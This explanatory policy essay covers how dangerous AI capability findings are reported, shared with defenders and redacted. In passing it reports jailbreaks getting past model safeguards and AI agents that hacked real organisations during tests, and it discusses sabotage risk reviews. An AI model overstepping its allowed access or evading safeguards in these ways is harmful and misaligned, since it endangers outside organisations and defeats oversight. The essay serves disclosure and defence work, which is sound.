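The chance of a leak grows with the number of people who hold a document. Suppose each of n people leaks it with probability p, independently of the others. Each person keeps it secret with probability 1 − p, so all n keep it secret with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| People who hold the document | Chance of a leak if p = 1% | Chance of a leak if p = 0.1% |
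|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |

The values of p are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often officials leak reports of this kind. Leaks also aren't fully independent. If 200 people read a document on the same server, one break-in could expose it however careful they all were. When leaks tend to happen together, the formula overstates the chance of at least one for a given p, but a badly protected server also raises p for everyone who uses it. The calculation is therefore better for comparing arrangements than for predicting a leak.

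An agency can reduce the risk of a leak by letting fewer people read a report or by making each reader more careful. Fifty people who each have a 0.1% chance of leaking create about the same risk as five people who each have a 1% chance. If an agency needs many readers, it can partly compensate with training, secure rooms and machines that prevent copying.

The risk of a leak also grows with time. If each person who holds the document has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that at least one of five people leaks it is about 5% after one year and 22% after five. An agency should therefore delete its copies of the tester's transcripts once it has checked them, provided the company keeps the originals and a hash commitment can show that nobody has changed them.

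The calculation also supports dividing a report by level of detail. Suppose 200 officials know that a model has crossed a biological threshold, but only five of them see the prompts and answers. If p is 1%, someone will quite likely leak that the threshold was crossed, but the chance that the operational detail leaks is only about 5%.

### The precedent of classified complaints

American intelligence agencies have long dealt with complaints that are secret. An employee can complain to an inspector general, an internal watchdog who decides whether the matter is an "urgent concern" that Congress should hear about. Bertrand (2026), in *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence*, explains that federal law also lets employees take such a complaint directly to the congressional intelligence committees. They must first get guidance from the office of the Director of National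 Intelligence on how to send it securely. The two AI channels' public pages offer no equivalent guidance. A dispute that came to light in 2026 shows what can happen when such guidance is delayed.

On 21 May 2025, an intelligence employee filed a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director. It alleged that the distribution of a highly classified report had been limited for political reasons, and that an intelligence agency's lawyers had failed to tell the Justice Department about a possible crime. In June the acting inspector general found that the first allegation did not appear credible and that she could not assess the second. The employee still wanted to go to the committees and needed guidance from Gabbard's office to do so. According to Bertrand, the inspector general's office asked for that guidance at least once a month.

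Gabbard gave her approval on 30 January 2026, more than eight months after the complaint. CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay* (2026) reports that the new inspector general, Christopher Fox, hand-delivered the complaint to Congress. Several of the congressional leaders who oversee the intelligence agencies read it with their staff and returned it.

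People disagree about the reasons for the delay. Gabbard's office blamed a government shutdown and a long legal review of the complaint's classified details, according to AP's *Complaint accuses Gabbard of playing politics with intelligence, which spy agency rejects* (2026). In the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard denies hiding whistleblower complaint*, Gabbard denied hiding it and said she had first seen it about two weeks earlier, when she reviewed it to give the guidance. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said congressional leaders had to negotiate for six months to get it. Fox wrote that he would probably not have treated the complaint as urgent, so Congress may have waited eight months for a weak complaint.

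Even then, the employee had no guidance on speaking to the full committees. When the employee's lawyer offered to meet lawmakers, the Director's lawyers warned him that he or his client could face criminal charges for revealing classified material, according to AP's *Gabbard’s office warns attorney against sharing classified complaint with Congress* (2026). Whistleblower Aid (2026), which represents the employee, replied that it had asked for guidance several times and received none. On 24 February, Warner and a senior House Democrat wrote to Gabbard to complain that the guidance was still missing (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2026).

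The physical precautions in this case would suit the tester's transcripts well. An official could carry them to a few specialists, watch them read, and take the papers away. AP reported that hand delivery would take only a few days. Most of the eight months passed before anyone had permission to deliver the complaint. An AI agency that copied these precautions should set a deadline, measured in days, for deciding how to share a report. It should also name a second official to make that decision when a complaint concerns the official who would normally make it.

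The tight restrictions on the complaint did not keep its subject secret. Soon after the complaint's existence became public, newspapers citing anonymous sources described an intercepted telephone call that had supposedly prompted it. AP could not immediately confirm those reports. If they were accurate, the long dispute had drawn attention to the intelligence that the restrictions were meant to protect.

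### Which agencies are fit to receive a report

Kolt and colleagues set four requirements for a government body that receives safety information from AI companies:

- *Information security.* It can protect highly sensitive material from theft and misuse.
- *Technical competence.* It can understand and analyse the report, which in the tester's case requires biologists as well as AI specialists.
- *Governance capacity.* It has the resources and the legal authority to respond.
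- *Independence.* It has reasons to act consistently and impartially, whoever the report concerns.

The EU AI Office comes closest on paper. It has promised to restrict access to whistleblowers' reports, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act. Help Net Security puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But AIWI cautions that the office is still unproven as an enforcer. Judging a laboratory protocol also takes expertise that knowledge of AI law doesn't provide.

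In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives companies' reports, and the Attorney General can enforce SB 53 in court. The Office has experience coordinating emergency responses, but SB 53 gives it no power to delay a model's release. The Attorney General would need outside help with the science. Britain's AI Security Institute has the scientific expertise but lacks the legal power.

In 2024 Kolt and colleagues named several possible American recipients for reports, including the US AI Safety Institute, the National Security Council and the Federal Trade Commission. They called the combination of all four qualities a new "muscle" that governments would need time and talent to develop. Independence may be the hardest to guarantee, because the government may also be a customer of the company or may want the company's models to beat foreign rivals. The Gabbard dispute suggests that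 an agency should decide in advance who takes over when its leaders have an interest in the outcome.

Kolt and colleagues suggest that different agencies could receive different kinds of information, with biosecurity specialists handling biological risks and a cybersecurity agency handling hacking. For the tester's finding, a few government biologists could examine the prompts and answers in a secure room. The body with legal power over the company would receive only their judgement, the test's design and the scores. Its officials would have to rely on the biologists without seeing the evidence themselves, so they should at least ask whether the biologists disagreed and what would change their minds.

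## Who else is told, and when

If a few government biologists read the tester's transcripts and agree that the model is dangerous, they still can't reduce the danger alone. Someone has to decide which companies and agencies to tell, in what order, and how long to wait before telling the public. People in computer security settled on an answer to a similar problem decades ago, and most proposals for AI start with it.

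### How researchers disclose software flaws

A researcher who finds a flaw in a program first reports it privately to the company that makes the program. The company gets a limited time to fix the flaw, often a few months, and then the researcher may publish. This practice is called coordinated disclosure, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, call it a hard-won compromise between researchers and software companies. The delay keeps criminals from learning of the flaw before users can protect themselves, and the prospect of publication gives the company a reason to hurry.

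One software flaw may affect products from several companies. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has accepted reports of flaws, helped the affected companies arrange fixes, and published advisories once the fixes were available. A guide that O'Brien and colleagues quote describes someone who has found a flaw and keeps asking what to do with the information and whom else to tell, until the answers are "nothing" and "no one". Reaching that point with a dangerous AI capability could take years.

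### Where the comparison fails

A dangerous capability may have no patch. Fixing a software flaw removes only a mistake, but removing the knowledge that lets a model help a poisoner may also stop it from helping a vaccine researcher. The developer can add a filter, but a thief who copied the model's weights could run it without one. If no fix is coming, publishing after three months would inform attackers before anyone was safer. The publication date should therefore depend on how well prepared the defenders are, and it may have to change.

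Other models may soon have the same capability, so fixing one doesn't end the danger either. O'Brien and colleagues note that better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost of training a model of a given ability. Cancelling the tester's release would therefore only gain time.

Many of the people who could use that time work outside AI development, and some need more detail than a DNA supplier does. To stock a treatment, a hospital has to know roughly which disease to expect, and telling it that comes close to naming the agent. Health officials could instead ask hospitals to prepare for a broad group of diseases without giving a specific reason, but the preparation would be slower and less exact.

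Defenders in biology have one advantage over those in computer security. On a Microsoft Research podcast, Tessa Alexanian of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, noted that a biological threat can't hurt anyone until somebody physically produces it. Suppliers of the materials therefore have a chance to stop it, and in one case they were the ones who most needed a warning.

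### A gap in the screening of DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for sequences from known toxins and pathogens. In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They wanted to know whether AI tools for designing proteins could disguise a toxin so that this software would miss it. They worked only on computers and made no toxins.

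Anyone could download the design tools, so no developer could withdraw them. Only the screening software could realistically be repaired. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how the two scientists went to the chief executives and chief scientists of two leading DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. The disguised sequences passed through the existing filters.

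Horvitz and Wittmann then showed their paper to a few trusted contacts, some in government. A biosecurity official at the White House called the result the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity. In computer security, the term means a flaw that defenders don't know about and so have had no time to fix. The scientists formed a response team with DNA suppliers and firms that write screening software, and modelled it on the emergency teams that deal with software flaws.

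The team had to work out whom it could safely tell. It reasoned that people with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment in a few hours were already so close to the problem that they might as well be included. This is a sensible way to choose helpers, though expertise is no proof of good intentions. The circle widened in stages:

| When | Who learned of the gap |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | Two DNA suppliers, then a few trusted contacts, including White House officials |
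| The following ten months | The response team |
| About July 2024 | Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an association of DNA suppliers |
| December 2024 | The public, through an early version of the paper that left out some details |
| October 2025 | The public, through the full paper in *Science*, with the most sensitive data available on request |

The team spent the ten months on the repair. An early patch could recognise disguised versions of the first toxin, but it might have failed on others. The team therefore extended its tests to 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and 10 from viruses. When it told the consortium, which now has more than 40 members in 10 countries, it described the gap and said where to get the updated software. James Diggans of Twist, who chairs the consortium's board, recalled that members were grateful the team had kept the matter quiet until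 it had a solution.

### How well the repair worked

Before the repair, some screening tools flagged almost none of the disguised sequences that seemed most likely to work as toxins. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that the patches greatly improved detection of such sequences. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test that the same team later gave four patched tools. Two did well without further changes and exceeded the standard in the US government's screening framework. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous sequences and one raised too many false alarms, but upgraded versions of both did better.

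The patches will not last indefinitely. Current tools check whether sequences resemble known dangerous ones, and Wittmann and colleagues expect these tools to fail if AI becomes able to design working proteins unlike any known ones. Tools that screen sequences by what they do are still at an early stage. Diggans would like the whole study repeated every six months.

A patch also helps only if enough suppliers use it. Microsoft says suppliers around the world have adopted the patches. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* estimates that roughly 80% of commercial suppliers must screen orders to reduce the risk meaningfully. Screening can work without covering every supplier if buyers can't tell which ones don't screen. A journalist who published a list of those suppliers would create an attention hazard, even with good motives.

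The original danger may have been smaller than it looked. Later laboratory work with harmless proteins suggests that current design tools may not be good enough to make proteins that both work and evade the patched software. The team couldn't have known this in 2023, and waiting for such evidence before warning anyone would have left the gap open.

### Controlled access to the data

The team received conflicting advice on how much to publish. Some experts wanted full openness so that other researchers could reproduce the work and build on it, while others feared that the details would help attackers. When the team submitted its paper with some details missing, the reviewers for *Science* asked for more of them.

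The team then asked how much each kind of data would help an attacker who already had the freely available tools. As a result, it published more than it had in the early version. It sorted the rest into three tiers: the disguised sequences, the same sequences with a note of whether the screening software had caught them, and the computer code.

IBBIS holds this material. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that researchers who want it must give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Approved researchers sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. Alexanian says rejected applicants receive the reasons and can reply. IBBIS can release material once the danger has passed, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for this.

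Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard. The arrangement lets sceptical researchers check the findings, but it isn't fully independent because Alexanian, IBBIS's technical lead, co-wrote the paper.

Almost everything known about the case comes from people who took part in it, so it may have gone less smoothly than they describe. The circumstances were also unusually favourable, because a repair was possible, a small industry could apply it, and Horvitz could reach chief executives and the White House. A freelance biologist would find it much harder to reach such people. The tester also has only six weeks. If DNA suppliers needed ten months to prepare for her finding, her company would have to postpone its release by more than eight months.

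### Finders, coordinators and defenders

O'Brien and colleagues propose a permanent system, so that a finder wouldn't need such connections. Finders would send their reports to a coordinator in the US government, which would pass the serious ones to defenders. The coordinator would need expertise, security and independence, as in Kolt and colleagues' list of requirements, and also the trust of both companies and agencies. O'Brien and colleagues considered four homes for it:

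| Candidate | What it would bring |
|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Experience of receiving reports on AI capabilities and administering export controls |
| US AI Safety Institute | Expertise in AI safety, and no regulatory powers for companies to fear |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Experience of sharing warnings about cyber threats with agencies and companies, and an exemption that lets it hold private meetings |
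| Department of Energy's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies | Secure facilities for testing models, and links to nuclear security officials |

They did not choose between these options, and US policy has since changed. In 2024 an executive order by President Biden required AI companies to report some test results to the Bureau of Industry and Security. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the US AI Safety Institute has become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A coordinator without regulatory powers would probably receive more candid reports, but it would have to work closely with an agency that could delay a release.

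O'Brien and colleagues would also appoint a lead agency for each kind of danger to run a working group of other agencies, companies and civil-society organisations. The coordinator would send the tester's report to the biology group. If a report fitted no group, such as one about a model that could copy itself to other computers, the coordinator would handle it until someone found a more suitable place for it. Reports of a threat to hundreds or thousands of lives would go to the President and the National Security Council.

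One advantage they see is that the coordinator could send a report to the whole group at once, perhaps through a mailing list or a more secure channel. That would save time but increase the risk of a leak. For the tester's finding, the coordinator could send the group a short notice and let the lead agency decide who needs more detail.

To help the coordinator and the defenders decide what to do first, O'Brien and colleagues suggest adapting a method CISA uses for software flaws. It assigns each flaw a level of response, such as "track", "attend" or "act", based on factors like the possible harm to the public, rather than a score out of ten. Everyone has to understand the categories the same way, because one official might take "high" impact to mean ten expected deaths and another a thousand.

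### Their cyber scenario

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the system with an invented case:

1. Partway through training a model, an AI company discovers that it has become much better at finding and exploiting flaws in the computers that run critical infrastructure.
2. The company reports this to the coordinator.
3. The coordinator passes the report to CISA, which leads the group for cyber threats.
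4. CISA verifies the test result, finds it alarming and alerts the National Security Council. Meanwhile, the company guards the model more closely and prepares limits on its use.
5. Federal agencies and the company use the model to find flaws in several kinds of infrastructure, so that the flaws can be repaired. Policymakers also require AI developers to protect their models better against theft.
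6. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model and uses it to attack American infrastructure, with little effect.

The story assumes that the company reports promptly, that CISA has the skill to check the result, and that the hostile country takes a year to catch up. It also depends on the fact that a model that finds software flaws for an attacker can find the same flaws for the people who repair them. In the biological scenario, officials explore whether an AI design tool could speed up work on vaccines, but a vaccine still takes much longer to test and produce than a software patch.

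### The danger of too many reports

Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed said that existing definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague. A company that can't tell what it must report may send everything to avoid being punished for an omission, and the coordinator could then overlook the serious reports. O'Brien and colleagues cite CyberTipline, an American service for reports of child sexual abuse material, which has had trouble managing the reports it receives. Vague definitions can also lead a company to withhold a report for fear that the law's protections won't cover it.

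They expected the coordinator to receive between 100 and 1,000 reports a year and to need about 15 staff and $8 million a year. At the upper end, about 20 reports would arrive every week, and the staff would also have to maintain the reporting system and their contacts with companies and agencies. If vague rules led to five times as many reports, a serious one could wait a long time.

O'Brien and colleagues propose giving trusted reporters, such as AI companies and known experts, an electronic signature that marks their reports as high priority. This would speed up sorting, but an unknown researcher's report would wait longer, and an anonymous employee couldn't use a signature that revealed who she was. O'Brien and colleagues also want a specialist whistleblower unit with staff who know enough about AI to recognise an urgent warning. That unit could handle the tester's report separately.

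Clearer definitions would help more than faster sorting. But a strict threshold could hide a danger that grows gradually, and several of the experts warned that small improvements in a model can add up. Periodic summaries, like those that could accompany Apollo Research's scale, would let the coordinator track these improvements.

### A classified center for AI threats

In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, writes that the United States still had no established way for government and industry to share information about biological risks from AI. Her main example of improvisation is a dispute over two Anthropic models. She proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center.

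Anthropic had judged the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 so hazardous that it slowed the release and gave defenders controlled access first. On 12 June 2026 the government forced the company to withdraw Mythos 5 and a more restricted version, Fable 5. Anthropic disagreed, saying the cause was a narrow jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards that worked only in limited circumstances. It restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman calls this a "pickup game" because the two sides had no agreed facts and made up the rules as they went.

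Her center would let companies and government exchange classified information. Companies would supply dangerous prompts and outputs, their findings about models, and signs that hostile groups were trying to misuse a model. Officials would tell them what intelligence agencies knew about those groups. The tester might then learn whether anyone was struggling with the step that her model makes easier, which is the largest gap in her knowledge.

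O'Brien and colleagues designed their system to warn anyone who could reduce the harm. Hersman's fusion center would be better at judging threats than at spreading warnings. She expects that only a small number of people, all US citizens, would have clearance to use it. Others would get versions with the secret parts removed. A DNA supplier with no cleared staff would still need someone to turn the center's conclusions into plain instructions. The center is also meant for companies, whereas the coordinator would accept reports from whistleblowers and independent researchers.

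Hersman wants a firewall that stops officials from using what companies share for punitive regulation or law enforcement. This would make companies more willing to report, but the agreement would have to say whether a regulator could use a report to delay a release. If the regulator couldn't, the people who best understood the danger might be unable to help those with the power to stop it. The firewall could forbid fines based on a company's own report and still allow urgent safety measures.

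The law can also deter companies from sharing findings. Hersman says a company could face civil or criminal penalties under export-control rules for transmitting certain weapons-related findings, so its lawyers may think it safer not to share them. Companies that pool information also risk breaking competition law. A formal center could reduce both risks by deciding who may receive which information, and by combining anonymized data itself so that competitors don't have to exchange it with each other. Changing some of the export rules might require new legislation.

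She would start with biology. She urged officials to plan the center under a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, although the memorandum did not call for a center.

### When a finding affects several companies

An outside researcher may discover that one jailbreak gets past the safeguards of several companies' models. Companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, so it resembles a software flaw more than the tester's finding does. The dangerous answers it reveals are a separate problem that may also concern people outside those companies.

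*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a proposal by 34 authors for an AI Disclosure Coordination Center. A researcher would fill in one standard report, and the center would send it to everyone who might have to act, including developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the center would set the length of the delay and help handle companies' requests to extend it.

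The standard report explains how to reproduce the flaw. That is useful for most flaws, such as a chatbot that gives bad mental health advice, but a method for getting a model to help with biological weapons shouldn't go to every app maker. In that case, the center could send the method only to the developers who must repair their models, and tell the others to install an update.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that researchers still had few good options for reporting jailbreaks. Both look for jailbreaks themselves, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, so they know the problem at first hand but also have a stake in it. They say OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. To report one involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, a researcher had to be accepted into a programme and sign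 a non-disclosure agreement. The companies graded the severity of reports themselves, using criteria that researchers couldn't see.

The other companies offered less. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now called SpaceXAI, evidence that a jailbreak worked for many kinds of dangerous request, including one about chemical weapons. He received only an automated reply. Google relied on feedback buttons and a legal complaint form inside its products, which gave researchers no way to describe the method or find out what happened to their reports.

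The non-disclosure agreements may prevent researchers from warning a second company whose model has the same flaw. Anthropic has looser rules for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can report one without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference. Another possible reason is that dangerous biological answers remain dangerous after the company fixes the jailbreak. That would justify keeping the answers and full prompts secret, but it would hardly justify hiding the fact that the flaw existed.

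Their own proposal makes a similar distinction. Researchers would keep harmful answers and full prompts confidential, but could warn governments and other affected companies, and could discuss the flaw in general terms after a repair or a set delay. An independent organisation would grade reports and notify all the affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Simultaneous notice makes sense for a flaw in models that the public already uses, because every affected developer needs to start repairs. For an unreleased model like the tester's, it would be safer to tell smaller groups in stages, as in the DNA case.

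Part of this system now exists. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center. The tool is at an early stage and will work only if AI companies respond to the reports.

### Safe harbours for researchers

A researcher who tries to get dangerous answers from a model usually breaks the developer's terms of use. Longpre and Appel want developers to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers unless there is evidence that they broke the developer's rules for testing. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, existing safe harbours may not cover jailbreaks, because developers often exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

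A company can give up only its own right to sue, so protection from prosecution would have to come from the government. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a researcher could face criminal penalties if a model worked out nuclear secrets and revealed them to him. Checking an answer could also be a crime, for example if he made an illegal drug to test the model's design. The government could reasonably protect someone who questions a model and reports the answers in confidence, but not someone who makes a weapon or posts the answers online.

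Companies fear liability too, which gives them a reason to leave a researcher's email unanswered. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that a record of a known risk could later help injured people prove negligence. O'Brien and colleagues recommend copying the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects organisations from liability for sharing information under its rules. Such a law should protect companies when they pass on a warning, but not when they fail to act on it. Otherwise the tester's managers could report her finding, release the model unchanged, and claim protection for both.

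### What developers tell one another

Developers can also warn each other without a coordinator. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues found that companies held back from sharing information partly because they didn't know whether competition law allowed it.

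Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use the agreement to exchange data on jailbreaks and ways to stop them, and to publish figures on how much they use it. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the agreement has led to many warnings or almost none.

The tester's company could use a channel like this to suggest that other developers test their models for the same kind of laboratory skill. It might hesitate because competitors would guess that its release had run into problems. Developers outside the Forum might not hear of the warning, and DNA suppliers and hospitals would not hear of it unless someone else told them.

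## What the public is told

So far, the tester's warning has gone only to people who agreed to keep it confidential. Her company or a regulator must eventually decide what to tell the public, which includes other scientists, journalists, the company's customers and anyone who might want to misuse the model.

### The case for openness

Outsiders can notice what a company has overlooked. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes an eleven-month oversight. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to the models to help train them. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Staff later read 92 of the 1,197 conversations that an AI model had flagged as high risk, and found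 no clearly concerning misuse. But Anthropic had not considered these platforms in its first risk report, published in February 2026 while the gap was still open. If that report had listed every place where the filters ran, a sceptical reader might have asked about the places missing from the list.

Publication also reaches people whom nobody thought to warn. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company during a test. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that these events prompted Anthropic to re-examine its own tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which its models had hacked real organisations. If OpenAI had only reported confidentially to a regulator, Anthropic would have made this discovery only if an official had guessed that it might have the same problem and told it to look. One reason Anthropic now gives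 for publishing its own failures is that other developers can check for the same gaps.

Publicity puts pressure on regulators as well as companies. Without it, an official can ignore the tester's report and hardly anyone outside his office will know the report exists. Companies tend to disclose little voluntarily. CalMatters cites a Stanford group that studied 13 AI companies and found that only three regularly reported incidents. The average transparency score had fallen over the previous year. The public also bears the risk, and voters can't judge whether a law is adequate if they never hear about the dangers it failed to catch.

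### The case for secrecy

If the tester's company withholds the name of the hazardous step this year, it can still publish it next year, but it can't take the name back once it is public. The company can also privately warn the defenders it knows about, such as DNA suppliers. Publication would then mainly inform people the company didn't choose to tell, a few of whom may be the people the tester is worried about.

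Private reporting to regulators can provide much of the scrutiny and pressure that public disclosure is meant to provide. A government biologist who has the transcripts is more likely to find a mistake in the test than thousands of newspaper readers are, and a regulator that can stop a release can put more pressure on a company than bad press can. On this view, a regulator that is too weak should be given more power.

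Some knowledge also helps attackers much more than it helps anyone else. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, give the example of research on enriching uranium. If scientists had published it freely in the 1960s, countries such as India and Pakistan would have become better able to destroy each other's cities but hardly better able to protect their own, because centrifuge designs are no help in building defences such as bunkers.

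Much of the case for openness concerns the conduct of companies and officials, whereas the case for secrecy is mostly about technical detail. A company could therefore often satisfy both by publishing when it learned of a danger, whom it told and what it did, but not how to repeat the test. Four Comcast employees made a similar argument, published by Aspen Digital, about who should get early access to AI models with strong hacking abilities. They want public rules on eligibility and say that computer security improved through openness about process, not through exposure of the flaws. Comcast is a large network operator that might well qualify for early access under such rules, but their argument doesn't depend on that interest.

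Information about a company's conduct is sometimes hard to separate from hazardous information. The statement "We delayed the release for two months after a biology test" describes the company's conduct, but it is also an attention hazard, because it could draw malicious users to the model's biology capabilities.

### When publication helps defenders more

Shevlane and Dafoe offer a way to judge whether a disclosure would prevent more misuse than it causes. They ask whether attackers would have acquired the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. They ask the same about defenders, and also how many people would work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it would be to put into practice everywhere. The answers for a software flaw are very different from those for the tester's finding.

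| Question | A flaw in a widely used program | The tester's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers learn of it anyway? | Quite likely, since new flaws are fairly easy to find | Perhaps within a year, if other developers release similar models |
| Could they use it? | Sometimes at once, if the report includes working code | More easily than a typical biology paper, though other steps would remain |
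| Is there a good defence? | Usually a patch, often within weeks | A filter for this model, but perhaps no treatment for the disease |
| How hard is it to spread the defence? | Automatic updates reach most users | Suppliers, hospitals and agencies must each change what they do |

Publishing the software flaw after the patch usually favours defenders, but publishing the biological finding would probably favour attackers. That is not true of every biological finding. If scientists could develop a treatment within a reasonable time, publishing might help them do so, and that could outweigh the danger.

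Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this a "Goldilocks zone". An AI model can bring more people into that zone by explaining a step they could not follow in a scientific paper. A published method for getting past the model's filters can do the same, since copying it may take no skill.

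Researchers often defend publication by arguing that someone else would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would disregard this argument because every group could make it, and the knowledge would then spread without anyone having decided that it should. They want researchers to ask what rule they would like their whole field to follow.

Shevlane and Dafoe's method doesn't produce a number, so two experts could agree on every answer in the table and still disagree about whether to publish. They also deliberately leave out benefits other than security, such as holding a company to account. They conclude only tentatively that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant share of cases. Their most practical advice is to judge each form of disclosure separately. For example, telling the public that a filter failed and now works has a different effect from publishing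 the prompts that defeated it.

### Redaction

SB 53 lets developers redact the documents that it makes them publish, which are chiefly their safety frameworks and their reports on new models. According to the California Legislature, a cut must be necessary for one of these purposes:

- to protect the developer's trade secrets
- to protect the developer's cybersecurity
- to protect public safety
- to protect the national security of the United States
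- to comply with a federal or state law

Avoiding embarrassment is not a permitted reason for cutting text. The published version must say what kind of information each cut removed and why, and the developer must keep the full text for five years. If the tester's company published her result without the hazardous step, it might write, "We have removed the name of a laboratory procedure to protect public safety." Readers would then know roughly what was missing, and could object if the company had cut four pages to remove one name.

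A developer has to describe a cut only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so a company could argue that even the words "laboratory procedure" reveal too much. That might occasionally be true, but a company could also use the argument to hide a paragraph showing that managers had ignored the tester for a month.

A company that cuts text only to spare itself embarrassment violates SB 53, but few people could detect the cut. The public sees only the label, and the law does not require the company to send the full text to an official. The Attorney General could try to obtain it during an investigation, but he would first need grounds for suspicion. Those would most likely come from an employee who has read both versions. If she works on catastrophic risk, the law protects her when she reports a suspected violation.

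A company can also withhold information without a visible redaction. SB 53 requires large developers to provide summaries of their risk assessments, and a company that leaves an awkward fact out of a summary has no redaction to label or justify. Someone would have to compare the summary with the full assessment to notice the omission. The ban on materially misleading statements might cover a serious omission, but it probably wouldn't cover every unflattering detail.

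The five-year retention period may be too short for a biological finding. If the company destroyed the full text in the sixth year and an attack followed in the seventh, investigators trying to learn what the company had known might find only the redacted version.

### What outside reviewers saw

A company can let an outsider read the full text of a report and tell the public whether the redactions are fair. Anthropic has done this with several reports on sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own contributes to a later catastrophe. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on the model Opus 4.6 gives two grounds for redaction: the text might directly increase the risk of misuse, or it might reveal commercial secrets to a degree that the public benefit does not justify. The second ground requires judging what the public would gain, and a company is badly placed to make that judgement alone.

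For a pilot report in 2025, Anthropic (2025) showed all the redacted text to METR, the testing organisation, and asked for its opinion of the cuts. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) applied four tests:

- *Scope.* What sort of material did the company remove, and how much?
- *Justification.* Do the reasons it gave in public match what it removed?
- *Balance.* Did it weigh its own interests fairly against the public's interest in transparency?
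- *Materiality.* Does any of the missing text bear on a point where the reviewer disagrees with the company?

Most of the cuts concerned how Anthropic filtered its training data, how it trained its models and how those models differed. METR thought the cuts were small and reasonable. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, so readers could trust that the rest of the text was complete.

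The review changed what the public learned. Anthropic had removed its evidence that one model was not dramatically more capable than an earlier one. METR's conclusions depended on this evidence, so METR asked for a summary. The final report then stated that Anthropic had shared an estimate of the increase in computing power behind the newer model, but it did not give the figure. Readers still had to trust METR, but they knew what it had relied on.

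METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the report on Opus 4.6, which had five redacted passages. Anthropic labelled four of them as intellectual property. METR found no intellectual property in one of these, though it agreed that the passage was commercially sensitive. Anthropic had removed the fifth for public safety, and METR would have added "operational security" to the label. METR thought that publishing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic and told the public little more about the risk, but that the company could have released part of one passage. These criticisms are mild, but they show that a reviewer with the full text can catch an inaccurate label that an ordinary reader could not.

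Besides the redacted passages, readers could not see some of what Anthropic told METR in private. The company answered more than two dozen questions from METR, and some answers led METR to withdraw or soften a criticism. In one case, METR had doubted a claim about what the company's training rewarded. Anthropic sent more results, including that an automated check had failed on 4% of the training environments and that staff had looked over those by hand. METR published that detail, which was not in the company's report. For another criticism that it withdrew, METR said only that Anthropic had explained the cause of a change in the model's behaviour, so the public cannot judge the explanation. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have published each piece of information it shared in private.

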